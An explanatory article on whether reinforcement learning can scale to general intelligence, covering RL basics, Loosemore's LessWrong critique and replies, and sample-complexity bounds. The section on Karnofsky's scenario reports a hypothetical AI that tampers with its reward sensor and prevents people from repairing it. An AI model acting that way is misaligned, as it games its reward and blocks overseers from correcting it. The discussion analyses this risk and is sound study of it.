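# Can reinforcement learning scale from micro-level adaptation to general intelligence?

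## What is reinforcement learning, and what would it mean for it to run a whole mind?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. After acting, the system receives a reward, a single number that measures how good the outcome was, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The reward does not show what the right action would have been. The idea comes from the psychology of animal learning, where experimenters trained rats to press levers for food pellets. Computer scientists later turned it into algorithms, which programs have used to learn to play board and video games and to pick up objects with a robot arm.

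Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can scale. Richard Loosemore argues in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, that it works only for tasks about as hard as those an insect performs. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that make up intelligence. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since "reinforcement learning" has several meanings and a system can use it in one small part or throughout.

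### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the part of a system that makes decisions, and everything else is the environment. Silver and colleagues define the agent narrowly, as only what turns observations into actions, so if a kitchen robot puts cups away on a shelf, its arm, motors and cameras all belong to the environment. The agent's next action is a function of the history, which is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. Textbooks usually replace the history with a state, a summary of the present situation that contains whatever matters for what happens next. An action can be as small as changing the voltage in one finger motor or as large as choosing which cup to fetch.

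The reward might be 1 when a cup reaches the shelf in one piece and 0 at every other moment. For a machine, a designer picks this number. It can merge several aims, for instance by subtracting a little for every second that the job takes, and it can also come from a person who watches and gives a thumbs-up. The agent's objective is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the total of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

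G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 10.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines it as a mapping from states to actions. The mapping can involve chance. For example, a robot might grip a glass gently with 90% probability and firmly with 10%. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Holding a cup therefore has a lower value for a clumsy robot than for a deft one, although the reward for shelving it is the same. Haas's *Reinforcement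 learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses making coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to the drink.

### Learning a value from experience

An agent seldom starts with correct values and has to learn them. Temporal-difference learning does this by correcting each estimate in the light of the next one. Suppose the agent is in state s, acts, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

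V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error. It compares what the agent now has reason to expect (the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the new state) with what it had predicted. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

Suppose the robot is holding a cup, a state whose value starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The robot shelves the cup, receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends, so V(s′) is 0. The error is 1, and the value rises to 0.1. On the second trial, the agent already predicts 0.1 of the reward, so the error is 0.9 and the value rises by 0.09 to 0.19. If the robot drops the next cup, the error is −0.19 and the value falls to 0.171. If it keeps succeeding instead, the value reaches about 0.65 after ten trials and passes 0.9 after twenty-two. The errors shrink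 as the predictions improve, and a fully predicted reward doesn't change the value.

Value also moves backwards through the task. Just before holding the cup, the robot is reaching for it, a state that brings no reward of its own. On the first trial the value of reaching stays at 0, because holding was still worth 0 when the robot got there. On the second trial holding is worth 0.1, and with γ = 0.9 the value of reaching rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. In a longer chain of steps, this simplest version of the method carries the effect of a reward back one step per trial.

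Haas takes a weather example from Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday at 60 per cent. Temporal-difference learning lowers Monday's figure on Tuesday, rather than waiting until Saturday to find out how wrong it was.

Many methods turn values into behaviour by estimating the value of each action in each state and usually picking the action with the highest estimate. An agent that always did this would never discover that an action it had rated low early on was the best available, so most methods add some exploration, such as a random action on one step in ten. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when good returns follow it.

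### Credit assignment and models

Suppose the cup falls. The grip may have been too weak, the arm may have jerked two seconds earlier, or the vision system may have misjudged the width of the handle. The reward is 0 in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions or internal parts caused a later reward or the lack of one. Longer delays and more candidate causes make the problem harder. In an artificial neural network, a web of simple units with numerical weights on the connections, every weight is a candidate. The backward movement of value in temporal-difference learning partly solves the problem, at least for actions.

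An agent can rely on trial and error alone, or it can also use a model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the first kind of algorithm model-free and the second model-based. A model-free robot has to drop wet glasses to learn that they slip. A model-based robot can predict that a glass will slip at a certain grip and choose a different grip, provided its model is accurate. It may have learned that model from observation alone, without any reward.

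The supporting machinery of an RL system is everything besides the reward-driven update, including models, perception, memory and search. Much of the dispute about RL is about how much of a system's success is due to this machinery and how much is due to the reward.

### Learning from correct answers

In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers. An engineer measures the best grip for each of a thousand cups, and the learner adjusts itself until its outputs match the measurements. A robot that learns by reward has to try different grips instead. If it grips a cup at 4 newtons and drops it, it has evidence that 4 newtons is a poor choice, but it must try 6 or 10 newtons to get evidence about those.

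Self-supervised learning also uses correct answers, but they come from the data, so nobody has to label anything. The learner sees part of the data, predicts the rest and compares its prediction with what is there. A robot could learn this way by predicting the next frame of its own video.

Language models begin with self-supervised learning on a very large scale, a stage called pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. At this stage the model takes no actions with consequences and gets no reward. Silver and colleagues credit predictive modelling of text with progress on grammar, summarisation and dialogue, but doubt that it is sufficient for everything people do with language, such as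 persuading a customer or dealing with a situation that no text describes. Developers can then train the model further with RL, treating a whole answer as an action and a score for the answer as the reward.

Pure RL is RL that starts without demonstrations, pretraining or a supplied model. A program can meet only some of these conditions. For example, a Go program might start without human games or pretraining but plan its moves using the built-in rules of Go, which are a supplied model.

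### A problem, a set of methods and a claim about minds

The phrase "reinforcement learning" (RL) can refer to the problem of how an agent can gather as much reward as possible in an environment it does not fully know. It can also refer to the algorithms devised for that problem, such as temporal-difference learning, or to the research field. Silver and colleagues compare the first two uses with "mountain climbing", which can mean the task of getting up a peak or the ropes and pitons that climbers use. Some people also use the phrase for the claim that brains actually learn in this way. Haas accepts a version of that claim but treats it as an extra assumption that an engineer can work on RL for decades without making.

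It is easy to confuse the RL problem with the methods used to solve it. A newborn gazelle that flees from a lion is doing well at the RL problem, if staying alive counts as reward. But it has had no time to learn to flee, so no method of learning from reward within its own lifetime can explain the behaviour. Silver and colleagues use this example to allow for innate knowledge. Their main hypothesis is about the problem, and holds that intelligence serves to maximise reward, whatever goes on inside the agent. They also conjecture that a particular kind of method would work, in which powerful agents develop general intelligence by trial and error in a rich enough environment, but they do not guarantee how much experience this would take.

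The behaviourist psychologists of the mid-twentieth century held that links between stimuli, actions and rewards explained all behaviour. Loosemore thinks that writers on AI risk assume the same mechanism would control a future machine with human intelligence, and he argues that it cannot scale that far. If he is right, the conjecture about trial-and-error learning is seriously weakened. The main hypothesis of *Reward is enough* could still be true, because some other process, such as evolution, might produce the agents that maximise reward.

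Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning runs a whole mind has to explain where the reward comes from. A robot's designer writes its reward, but an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and something in its brain has to determine how rewarding they are. Haas reports that researchers still debate how this happens. One proposal is that evolution built mechanisms that convert certain sensations into reward, and another is that people also set goals for themselves and compute reward from their distance to the goal.

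### One part of a robot, or all of it

In one version of the kitchen robot, engineers program the arm's movements, a vision system trained on labelled photographs finds the cups, and a planning program selects which to fetch first. Reward changes only the strength of the grip. Loosemore calls this micro-RL, reinforcement learning confined to a small part of a system. The grip controller is a complete RL agent by the formal definition. Its state is the type of cup, its action is a force, and its environment includes the rest of the robot. Each trial lasts a few seconds, and a dropped cup has few possible causes.

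Now suppose that the robot starts with no skills and has no demonstrations, pretraining or supplied model to build on. It receives camera images and sound, sends out motor commands, and every so often a person inspects the kitchen and scores how clean it is. Silver and colleagues use a kitchen robot with this reward to illustrate how many abilities one goal can require. The robot has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they go, follow a conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade small children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues leave open how the robot acquires these abilities. In global RL, Loosemore's term for RL that trains and controls the whole system, reward has to shape all of them. In the fullest sense, reinforcement learning would run a mind if all the mind's abilities came from reward and reward also determined how it used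 them.

Many real systems fall between these two robots. For example, developers may use reward to adjust every weight of a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. In that case RL is global because it changes the whole model, but it isn't pure because the model also learned in another way.

In this debate, general intelligence is best understood as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. Silver and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, and point to the variety of ways people move around, such as swimming and skiing, and communicate, such as writing and signing. The grip controller has no general intelligence, however well it grips, and a program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else has very little. The definition somewhat favours the case for RL, because it defines intelligence by goals and RL represents goals as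 rewards. But a system that had learned everything by imitating people could also satisfy it.

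## What is the argument that reward learning stops at the level of reflexes?

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also works on AI safety, published *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* on 31 October 2016 and defended it in the comments. He was objecting to how some organisations raise money. He believed that they frighten donors with stories about a superintelligent machine that runs on RL, and that nobody can build such a machine.

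Loosemore takes his main example from Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post explaining why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a priority. The post describes a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. It suggests that a much more capable successor, free to act outside the game, might discover that it could maximize its reward by altering the sensor that reports the reward, and then stop anyone from repairing the sensor. Karnofsky presented this as one of several technical problems. Loosemore objects to extrapolating from the game player to the successor.

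The commenter gjm doubted that AI-risk writers assume a superintelligence would be built by RL. After checking a research agenda, the relevant index entries in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a selection of LessWrong posts, gjm found nothing stronger than the suggestion that RL might be one ingredient. Loosemore answered from his memory of conversations. When he proposes a simple safeguard, such as a top-level goal that limits how much power a machine may seek, people tell him that the machine would have developed through RL, with no programmer there to write the goal. This disagreement doesn't affect whether RL can scale.

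### Five premises

In the mechanism Loosemore has in mind, a rat presses a lever by chance, a food pellet arrives, and the link between seeing the lever and pressing it grows stronger. The link is a single number. The rat doesn't plan, weigh alternatives or think about food. Loosemore accepts that RL works where the reward is clear and the possible courses of action are short and few. But he argues that for a whole mind, clear rewards are almost impossible to find, and the possible courses of action are enormously numerous and can last for years.

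His case, put together from the essay and the comments, has five premises:

1. Pure RL becomes infeasible above the level of reflexes or insects.
2. RL systems that do work succeed through their supporting machinery.
3. Low-level adaptation need not be RL.
4. RL is remarkable only if it explains intelligence as a whole.
5. The properties of micro-RL do not rise to higher levels of a system.

Premises 1 and 2 make the case against global RL. Premises 3 to 5 come from Loosemore's reply to a commenter who accepted much of that case but still expected to find some RL in human brains. Loosemore expects this too, but he argues that a small mechanism of this kind may be another sort of adaptation, that it would be unremarkable even if it were RL, and that it would reveal nothing about the goals of the whole mind.

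Loosemore uses the word "pure" more strictly than usual. He says DeepMind's Atari player is not pure because it contains "other mechanisms". On his reading, a pure system has almost nothing except the link between situation, action and reward. This makes premise 1 easy to defend but hard to test, since any system much more capable than an insect would presumably contain something he could call extra machinery.

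### The student and the equation

L'Hôpital's Rule is a calculus technique for fractions whose top and bottom both approach zero. For example, sin x / x looks like 0/0 as x approaches 0. Differentiating the top and bottom separately gives cos x / 1, which approaches 1, so sin x / x also approaches 1.

Loosemore asks why a student in a library would try a particular action on an equation. If the crude reward mechanism were the explanation, the student must once have tried the same action on the same equation by chance and enjoyed the result. The action would also have to beat everything else the student could do at that moment, such as singing on the table or driving home for a sandwich.

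The example raises two difficulties. A student has no history of rewards for an equation they have never seen, so the learning has to carry over from similar equations. Random behaviour would also almost never produce a correct use of the rule, which leaves nothing to reward. Loosemore adds a third difficulty, delay. Someone who goes to college may wait years for the job that pays off the loan, and hasn't been through college several times before to learn the connection.

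These objections hold against learning that only links a stimulus to a response, but they are weaker against later methods. With temporal-difference learning, a solved exercise or a good exam mark can acquire value long before the learner gets the job. A learner that represents equations by their features can treat a new 0/0 fraction like the ones it has already seen. One commenter pointed out that machine learning lets AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, discard most possibilities immediately instead of searching through them all.

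However, the features and AlphaGo's trained networks are the kind of extra machinery Loosemore means. His example shows that reward can't fully explain what the student does, but the student may still have learned from past rewards which techniques are worth trying.

### Credit for the machinery

On Loosemore's account, behaviourists dealt with cases that didn't fit their basic mechanism by adding to it. They might suppose, for example, that a person keeps records of past actions and occasionally scans them to strengthen some of the links. Eventually the additions provided the whole explanation, and psychologists stopped talking about reinforcement. Loosemore sees the same thing happening in AI. Some of the machinery is visible in the computer code, but the experimenter supplies the rest invisibly by choosing the learner's inputs. The kitchen robot's grip controller's task is easy partly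 because an engineer arranged for it to receive the type of cup rather than a camera image.

The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, a critique from within machine learning, also finds a fundamental flaw in RL that starts without prior knowledge or instruction, but it recommends adding both. Loosemore thinks that additions on this scale make RL pointless, because the reward-driven part becomes one adjustable number among thousands.

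But counting a system's parts is a poor way to judge how much each one contributes. Suppose two kitchen robots have identical vision, memory and planning, but one is rewarded for clean plates and the other for broken plates. If both learn well, one will clean plates and the other will break them. The reward is a tiny part of each robot, yet it accounts for the whole difference between them, although it explains very little about how either robot recognises a plate.

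### From a balanced stick to Winnie the Pooh

Loosemore claims that the resources RL needs grow exponentially as tasks get harder. He illustrates this with a series of increasingly hard tasks and the computing power each would take to learn.

| Task to learn by RL | Computing power needed, according to Loosemore |
|---|---|
| Balancing a stick on its end | An Arduino (a small, cheap circuit board) |
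| Controlling a model helicopter | A PC |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Google Brain, with tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Controlling an artificial rat that can get by in the real world | All the processing power on Earth, and more |
| Cooking a meal | All the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies |
| Being as smart as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe, converted into a computer |

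If the resources a task needs grow exponentially with its size n, they equal a × bⁿ, where a is the starting amount and each increase of 1 in n multiplies the total by b. Ten such increases multiply it by 1,024 if b is 2, but by only about 2.6 if b is 1.1. Loosemore doesn't say what n measures, which might be the number of possible situations or the number of steps before a reward. He also doesn't derive the rate of growth. He ranks the tasks by how hard they seem, so we can't calculate how far above Go the rat should be.

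The ladder's computing requirements are also incomplete. They specify processing power, which is a rate, but not running time, so they don't determine how much work the computer can do.

The Go and Atari rung raises another problem, because researchers had already reached it when Loosemore wrote. Go is difficult for people and no insect plays it, so the rung, taken at face value, contradicts premise 1, which puts the limit at the level of insects. Loosemore could answer that the Go programs weren't pure RL, as he says of the Atari player, which he compares to an amoeba or an insect. But then their computing needs can't show how quickly the needs of pure RL grow, and the three rungs above are forecasts.

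Loosemore makes a better argument in his comments, that global RL would take staggering amounts of computation and long waits to gather enough experience to compare the competing policies. The number of policies does grow exponentially with the number of states. An agent with ten states and four possible actions in each can follow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different policies, even counting only deterministic ones. With twenty states it can follow about a trillion. But the computation and experience needed for learning may not grow as fast, since temporal-difference learning doesn't have to test the policies one at a time.

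One commenter denied that RL needs exponentially growing resources. The commenter described it as a simple loop in which the agent predicts which action will bring the most reward and takes it. Nothing limits the method to short-term predictions, the commenter added, and people manage to predict the long term. This reply shifts the resource requirement to the predictor without removing it, because the agent still has to learn to predict well. Loosemore answered only that the commenter hadn't read the essay carefully.

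Loosemore also cites the record of working systems. The tasks at a 2008 RL competition included driving an underpowered car up a steep road, playing Tetris, hovering a simulated helicopter and keeping a football away from opposing robots. He considers hovering an insect-level task and reports that little had changed by the most recent competition. But a contest needs tasks that many teams can attempt, so its tasks are weak evidence of a method's limits. Loosemore also admits that he doesn't know whether researchers had tried to control complex real-world behaviour with RL and failed, or hadn't tried. A lack of attempts would not support premise 1 the way repeated failure would.

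### Small mechanisms inside a mind

Premise 3 is that low-level adaptation need not be RL. Loosemore's example is the visual system, where he is willing to bet that some adaptive mechanism builds the detectors for simple features. That mechanism might improve a single quantity, which one could choose to call a reward, but it might also improve several at once or follow rules that don't fit RL at all. Loosemore sees little reason to single out RL at this scale, which leads him to premise 4. He thinks RL becomes dramatic only as a theory of the whole mind, because only then can people imagine an AI using it to amplify its own intelligence without a programmer.

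Premise 5 is meant to rule out inferring a mind's character from the small RL mechanisms inside it. Loosemore points out that a computer's circuits work in binary, yet its programs needn't use binary numbers. The analogy shows that a low-level property may be absent at higher levels, but not that it always is. Binary storage, for example, makes many programming languages give 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, because binary can't represent these fractions exactly.

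### Crude RL or inclusive RL

Kaj Sotala replied to Loosemore that researchers no longer use the behaviourist definition. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines RL as a kind of problem, and any method well suited to solving it is an RL method. A method that analyses an equation at length before it acts would count as one.

Loosemore replies that if the machinery is good enough to handle real situations, he sees no reason why the final choice should depend on a single number, when it could emerge from thousands of parts working together. He also claims that, in practice, the machinery has become sophisticated only where researchers abandoned the reward signal and relied entirely on the machinery.

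Loosemore's argument in his exchanges with Sotala and others depends on what "RL" means. If it means the crude mechanism, an RL system might well do something bizarre, such as tampering with its own reward sensor, but it could never become intelligent enough to threaten anyone. If it covers any system that takes account of rewards "in a flexible and subtle way", the system might be as intelligent as a person, but no strong conclusion about its behaviour follows. Loosemore imagines a teenager who has to take out the trash and redefines "trash" as the contents of a bedroom wastebasket. He believes that anyone reasonably smart learns that such tricks backfire, and that designers could easily build similar checks into a system of the second kind.

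The dilemma is a useful warning against treating all RL systems alike. A proof about one learning algorithm doesn't automatically apply to everything that meets Sutton and Barto's definition. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on whether AI systems should act or only advise, even calls all problems reinforcement-learning problems. With a definition that broad, we learn almost nothing about a system from knowing that it solves an RL problem.

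But Karnofsky's scenario depends on a possibility between the two definitions, a clever system that still maximizes a single number. He calls tampering with the sensor a "formally correct solution to the reinforcement learning problem", whatever method the system uses to find it. He also suggests that tampering might appear only in a sophisticated system with a lot of real-world data.

To rule this out, Loosemore needs his claim that RL stops working once the rest of the system becomes clever. He supports it with the history of psychology and the fact that he knows of no counterexample. The teenager example doesn't help him here, because an agent that maximised reward with enough foresight would also avoid tricks that backfire, but would have no such reason to avoid one that worked.

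Another commenter proposed such a combination as a model of the human mind. Large-scale learning without rewards builds a rich set of concepts from the senses, and a crude RL algorithm uses those concepts to choose actions. On this view, RL is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Language models pretrained on text and then trained with rewards have a similar design. Loosemore objected that the commenter had claimed RL was necessary without proving it, which is true, and that the essay had already explained why that claim was wrong. However, the student and the college example show at most that reward is not sufficient.

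A commenter named Viliam suggested that RL plays a more modest role by pruning the options people consider. Someone working on a plan may find part of it frightening or embarrassing and drop it without noticing. Loosemore agreed that people notice rewards and that rewards guide their behaviour, but said this makes people only "somewhat sensitive to rewards". He and Viliam disagree more about how large a role reward must have for RL to count as an explanation than about how people behave.

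### Evidence that would bear on each premise

The best evidence on premise 1, that pure RL fails above the insect level, would come from systems that attempt increasingly hard tasks without demonstrations, pretraining or a supplied model. Researchers could plot how much experience each task takes against its difficulty, instead of sorting abilities into the levels of a ladder. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as extra machinery, so that nobody could explain away a success afterwards. *Position*, a paper on the limits of reasoning in language models, proposes training a model to reason by RL from scratch instead of by predicting text. A clear success would be strong evidence against the premise, but a failure would support it only if the attempt had enough computing power and a suitable set of tasks.

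Researchers can test premise 2, that the supporting machinery produces the success, by removing one component at a time. If a system does nearly as well without any reward-driven training, the machinery produces most of the success. How the machinery arose also matters, since reward may have trained the memory or the world model that now seems to produce the success.

Premise 3 requires a comparison in which the inputs stay the same and the rewards change. If the visual system develops the same feature detectors whatever the rewards are, RL doesn't build them. If the detectors change with the rewards, RL becomes a serious candidate, although attention could produce the same result by changing which inputs get through.

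Premise 4 is partly a judgement about what is worth noticing, which no experiment can settle. But it would be much less appealing if knowing that one small part of a mind learns by reward let scientists predict something they would otherwise miss, such as how a drug will change a person's choices.

Premise 5 implies that rewarding one small part of a system won't make the whole system behave like a reward learner. An experimenter could test this by training that part with different rewards and then observing the system on unrewarded tasks. If the system began to pursue the reward in those tasks too, a property of micro-RL would have appeared at a higher level, contrary to the premise.

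## Why does learning from reward alone become so expensive as tasks grow?

Loosemore claims that the needs of RL grow exponentially, but he doesn't derive the rate. We can calculate it for a simple lock with two buttons, left and right, that opens only after 20 correct presses in a row. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens, 0 if it doesn't, and no other feedback. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. A learner that presses at random needs about a million attempts on average, and one that never repeats a sequence still needs about half a million. Each press added to the combination doubles these numbers.

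Now suppose that a lock with the same buttons and combination gives a small reward after each correct press and lets the learner try again after a wrong one. The learner needs at most two presses for each position, so it opens the lock within 40 presses and takes 30 on average.

### Exploration, delay and credit assignment

Almost all of the million attempts are exploration, the search for any behaviour that earns a reward. Until the lock first opens, every reward and every predicted value is 0, so temporal-difference learning has no errors to learn from. After that, the learner can repeat the sequence that opened it.

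Delay alone barely makes learning harder. Suppose only the first press matters and the learner knows this, but the lock opens only after 19 more presses that have no effect. The learner tries left, then right if left fails, so it needs at most two attempts.

If only one of the 20 presses matters and the learner doesn't know which, the main difficulty is credit assignment, which means finding out which press made the difference. Exploration is easy because random pressing opens this lock half the time. A learner that keeps track of the possibilities can rule out about half of the remaining ones with each attempt, so after ten random attempts it has identified the right press about 96% of the time. It would need many more attempts if the outcome also depended on chance. If the right button opened the lock 51% of the time and the wrong one 49%, the learner would need thousands of attempts to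 tell them apart.

### Minsky's early account

Minsky's early survey of AI, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), pointed out that a machine that can check a proposed solution can in principle solve a problem by trying every possibility. He estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices in checkers and about 10¹²⁰ in chess. Even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess this way. Loosemore's rising estimates of computing needs resemble this calculation, but Minsky was describing blind search, which he wanted programs to avoid.

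One way to avoid it is hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes and keeps the ones that improve its score. Minsky noted that the effort of finding the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable settings. But hill-climbing fails on what he called mesas, flat regions where small changes don't change the score. The 20-press lock is almost entirely flat, because 19 correct presses earn the same reward as none.

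Minsky also described the credit-assignment problem, which is how to divide the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. If winning a game of chess involves a million internal decisions, a program could give each one a millionth of the credit, but he thought this would work only where the decisions were largely independent. As an example of failure, he cited a program by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs and reinforced the individual instructions in those that succeeded. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. An instruction that is useful in one program can be useless in another, so the credit has to go to groups of instructions that work together.

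Minsky concluded that a learning system can solve very hard problems only if it works through a graded series of easier ones, starts with advanced resources, or explores on the scale of organic evolution. He anticipated much of Loosemore's case by 55 years, but he thought that a good series of lessons and some way of reusing earlier results could overcome the difficulty.

### Bounds for small worlds

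Theorists have since worked out how much experience RL needs when the environment has a limited number of states. Suppose there are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm can find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible after about this many episodes:

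S × A × H³ / ε²

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier work had proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better on every problem of this size. The bound is polynomial, so it grows as a fixed power of each quantity and is eventually overtaken by exponential growth.

An agent with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode would need about 40,000 episodes to get within 1 point of the best total, out of a possible 10. With twenty states, it would need about 80,000. The number of deterministic policies grows about a millionfold, but the number of episodes only doubles because each visit to a state provides evidence about every policy that passes through it. This answers Loosemore's worry about comparing policies, at least for small worlds.

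The factor H³, which makes long tasks look hard to learn, arises because Zhang and colleagues let the environment's rules differ from step to step and let the total reward grow with the length of the episode. It has little to do with waiting for a reward. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) keeps the rules the same at every step and limits the total reward. Its algorithm's regret, meaning the reward lost while learning, then does not depend on the number of steps at all.

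The lock is consistent with the polynomial bound because it has far more states than buttons. If the learner can use only its record of presses so far, every partial sequence is a separate state, and there are about two million of them. If a display instead shows the number of correct presses so far, and a wrong press ends the attempt, there are only about twenty states. Pressing at random still takes about a million attempts, but a learner that returns to the furthest point it has reached and tries something new there needs at most 21, even though the reward still comes only at the end.

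Doubling the length of the lock multiplies the general bound by about 16 with the display, but multiplies the number of possible combinations by about a million without it.

### When the states are too many to visit

Most interesting environments have too many states for this bound to be much help. If a kitchen contains 30 cups and each is either clean or dirty, there are 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible states before we consider where the cups are. Each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the number of features.

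Language tasks have even more states. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each token a language model writes as an action and the sequence of tokens so far as the state. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences, too many for a model to learn a separate value for each.

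A learner in such an environment has to generalise from the states it has visited to similar ones. The simplest approach is to describe each state and action with d numerical features and to estimate the action's value as a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) ≈ θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

Here φ₁ to φ_d (phi) are the features, such as how heavy a cup is or how firm a grip is, and θ₁ to θ_d (theta) are the weights that the learner adjusts. If the features are good, one might expect the amount of experience needed to learn to depend on d, the number of features, and not on the number of states.

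### Good features are not always enough

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of samples needed can still be exponential. Their hard problem is essentially the lock, a tree with two choices at each level and a reward at only one of its endings.

The proof uses the fact that the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. Suppose the features of each ending of the lock point in a different one of these directions. Weights pointing in the direction of the winning ending would predict a value near 1 for that ending and near 0 for the others. Good weights therefore exist, but trying a losing ending reveals almost nothing about them, so the learner still has to search the endings. The argument needs a prediction error on the order of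 √(H/d), which is 0.1 for H = 20 steps and d = 2,000 features.

The problem remains even when the learner can represent the best policy perfectly. Suppose the lock has a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, and the learner has one weight for each press. The right signs for the 20 weights give the exact combination, but the feature doesn't indicate which signs are right. Du and colleagues proved exponential bounds of this kind even when the best action is clearly separated from the alternative. The bounds hold even when the learner knows exactly how every action changes the state, because it still has to find the reward. A neural network can't avoid them just by representing more complicated functions, since it can represent the linear ones too.

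Learning is efficient if the weighted sum predicts the optimal action values exactly and the environment involves no chance. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed that learning can be inefficient when the environment is random. In their construction, there are exponentially many actions and the final rewards are random. By the last step, the best action beats the others by an exponentially small amount, so the noise hides the difference.

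*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) adds the assumption that the best action is better than the others by a fixed amount. Learning then becomes efficient if the learner has a simulator that lets it start from any state, but still takes exponentially many attempts if it has to reach each state by acting. In the paper's example, every step has at least a 50% chance of ending the episode. The learner therefore survives 20 steps at most about once in a million attempts, and almost never reaches the states where it could learn something.

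| What the features predict | Conditions | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action values, approximately | No chance, effects of actions known | Exponential | Du and colleagues |
| Best policy, exactly | No chance, effects of actions known | Exponential | Du and colleagues |
| Best action values, exactly | No chance | Polynomial | Wen and Van Roy, reported by Du and colleagues |
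| Best action values, exactly | Chance, simulator | Exponential | Weisz and colleagues |
| Best action values, exactly | Chance, simulator, clear best action | Polynomial | Du and colleagues |
| Best action values, exactly | Chance, clear best action, no simulator | Exponential | Wang and colleagues |

Other proofs of efficient learning assume more structure. Some require the features to also predict how actions change the state, while others require them to predict the value of every policy, not just the best one. Wang and colleagues restore efficient learning in their setting by limiting how much outcomes vary by chance. These conditions are sufficient for efficient learning, but the proofs don't show how often real tasks satisfy them.

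### How much information a reward contains

Information theory gives another way to measure the cost. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is:

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers, so an attempt with a 50% chance of success provides 1 bit, the maximum. An attempt with a 1% chance provides about 0.08 bit on average, because the learner could nearly always have guessed that it would fail. A random attempt at the 20-press lock provides about 0.00002 bit. The combination takes 20 bits to specify, so at that rate the learner needs about a million attempts. If the learner instead gets a reward for each correct press, its first try at each position provides a full bit.

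Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models. In pretraining, picking the correct next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of the training. When the model later learns to reason by RL, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right.

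Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an answer in the early training of reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits of information per token. For long software tasks, he guesses that a model writes about a million tokens before it gets a result, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. He concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

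This comparison concerns how much a model could learn, and Ord warns that it may actually learn a different amount. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper about learning from answers that a program can check, measures the gap between the information a learner receives and the information it can use. A reward that gives partial credit can also contain more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score.

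Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board, while a reward always concerns the task at hand. You can open the lock with twenty bits about its combination, but not with a million bits about something else. We therefore can't use Ord's calculation to work out how much pretraining would be as useful as a given amount of RL.

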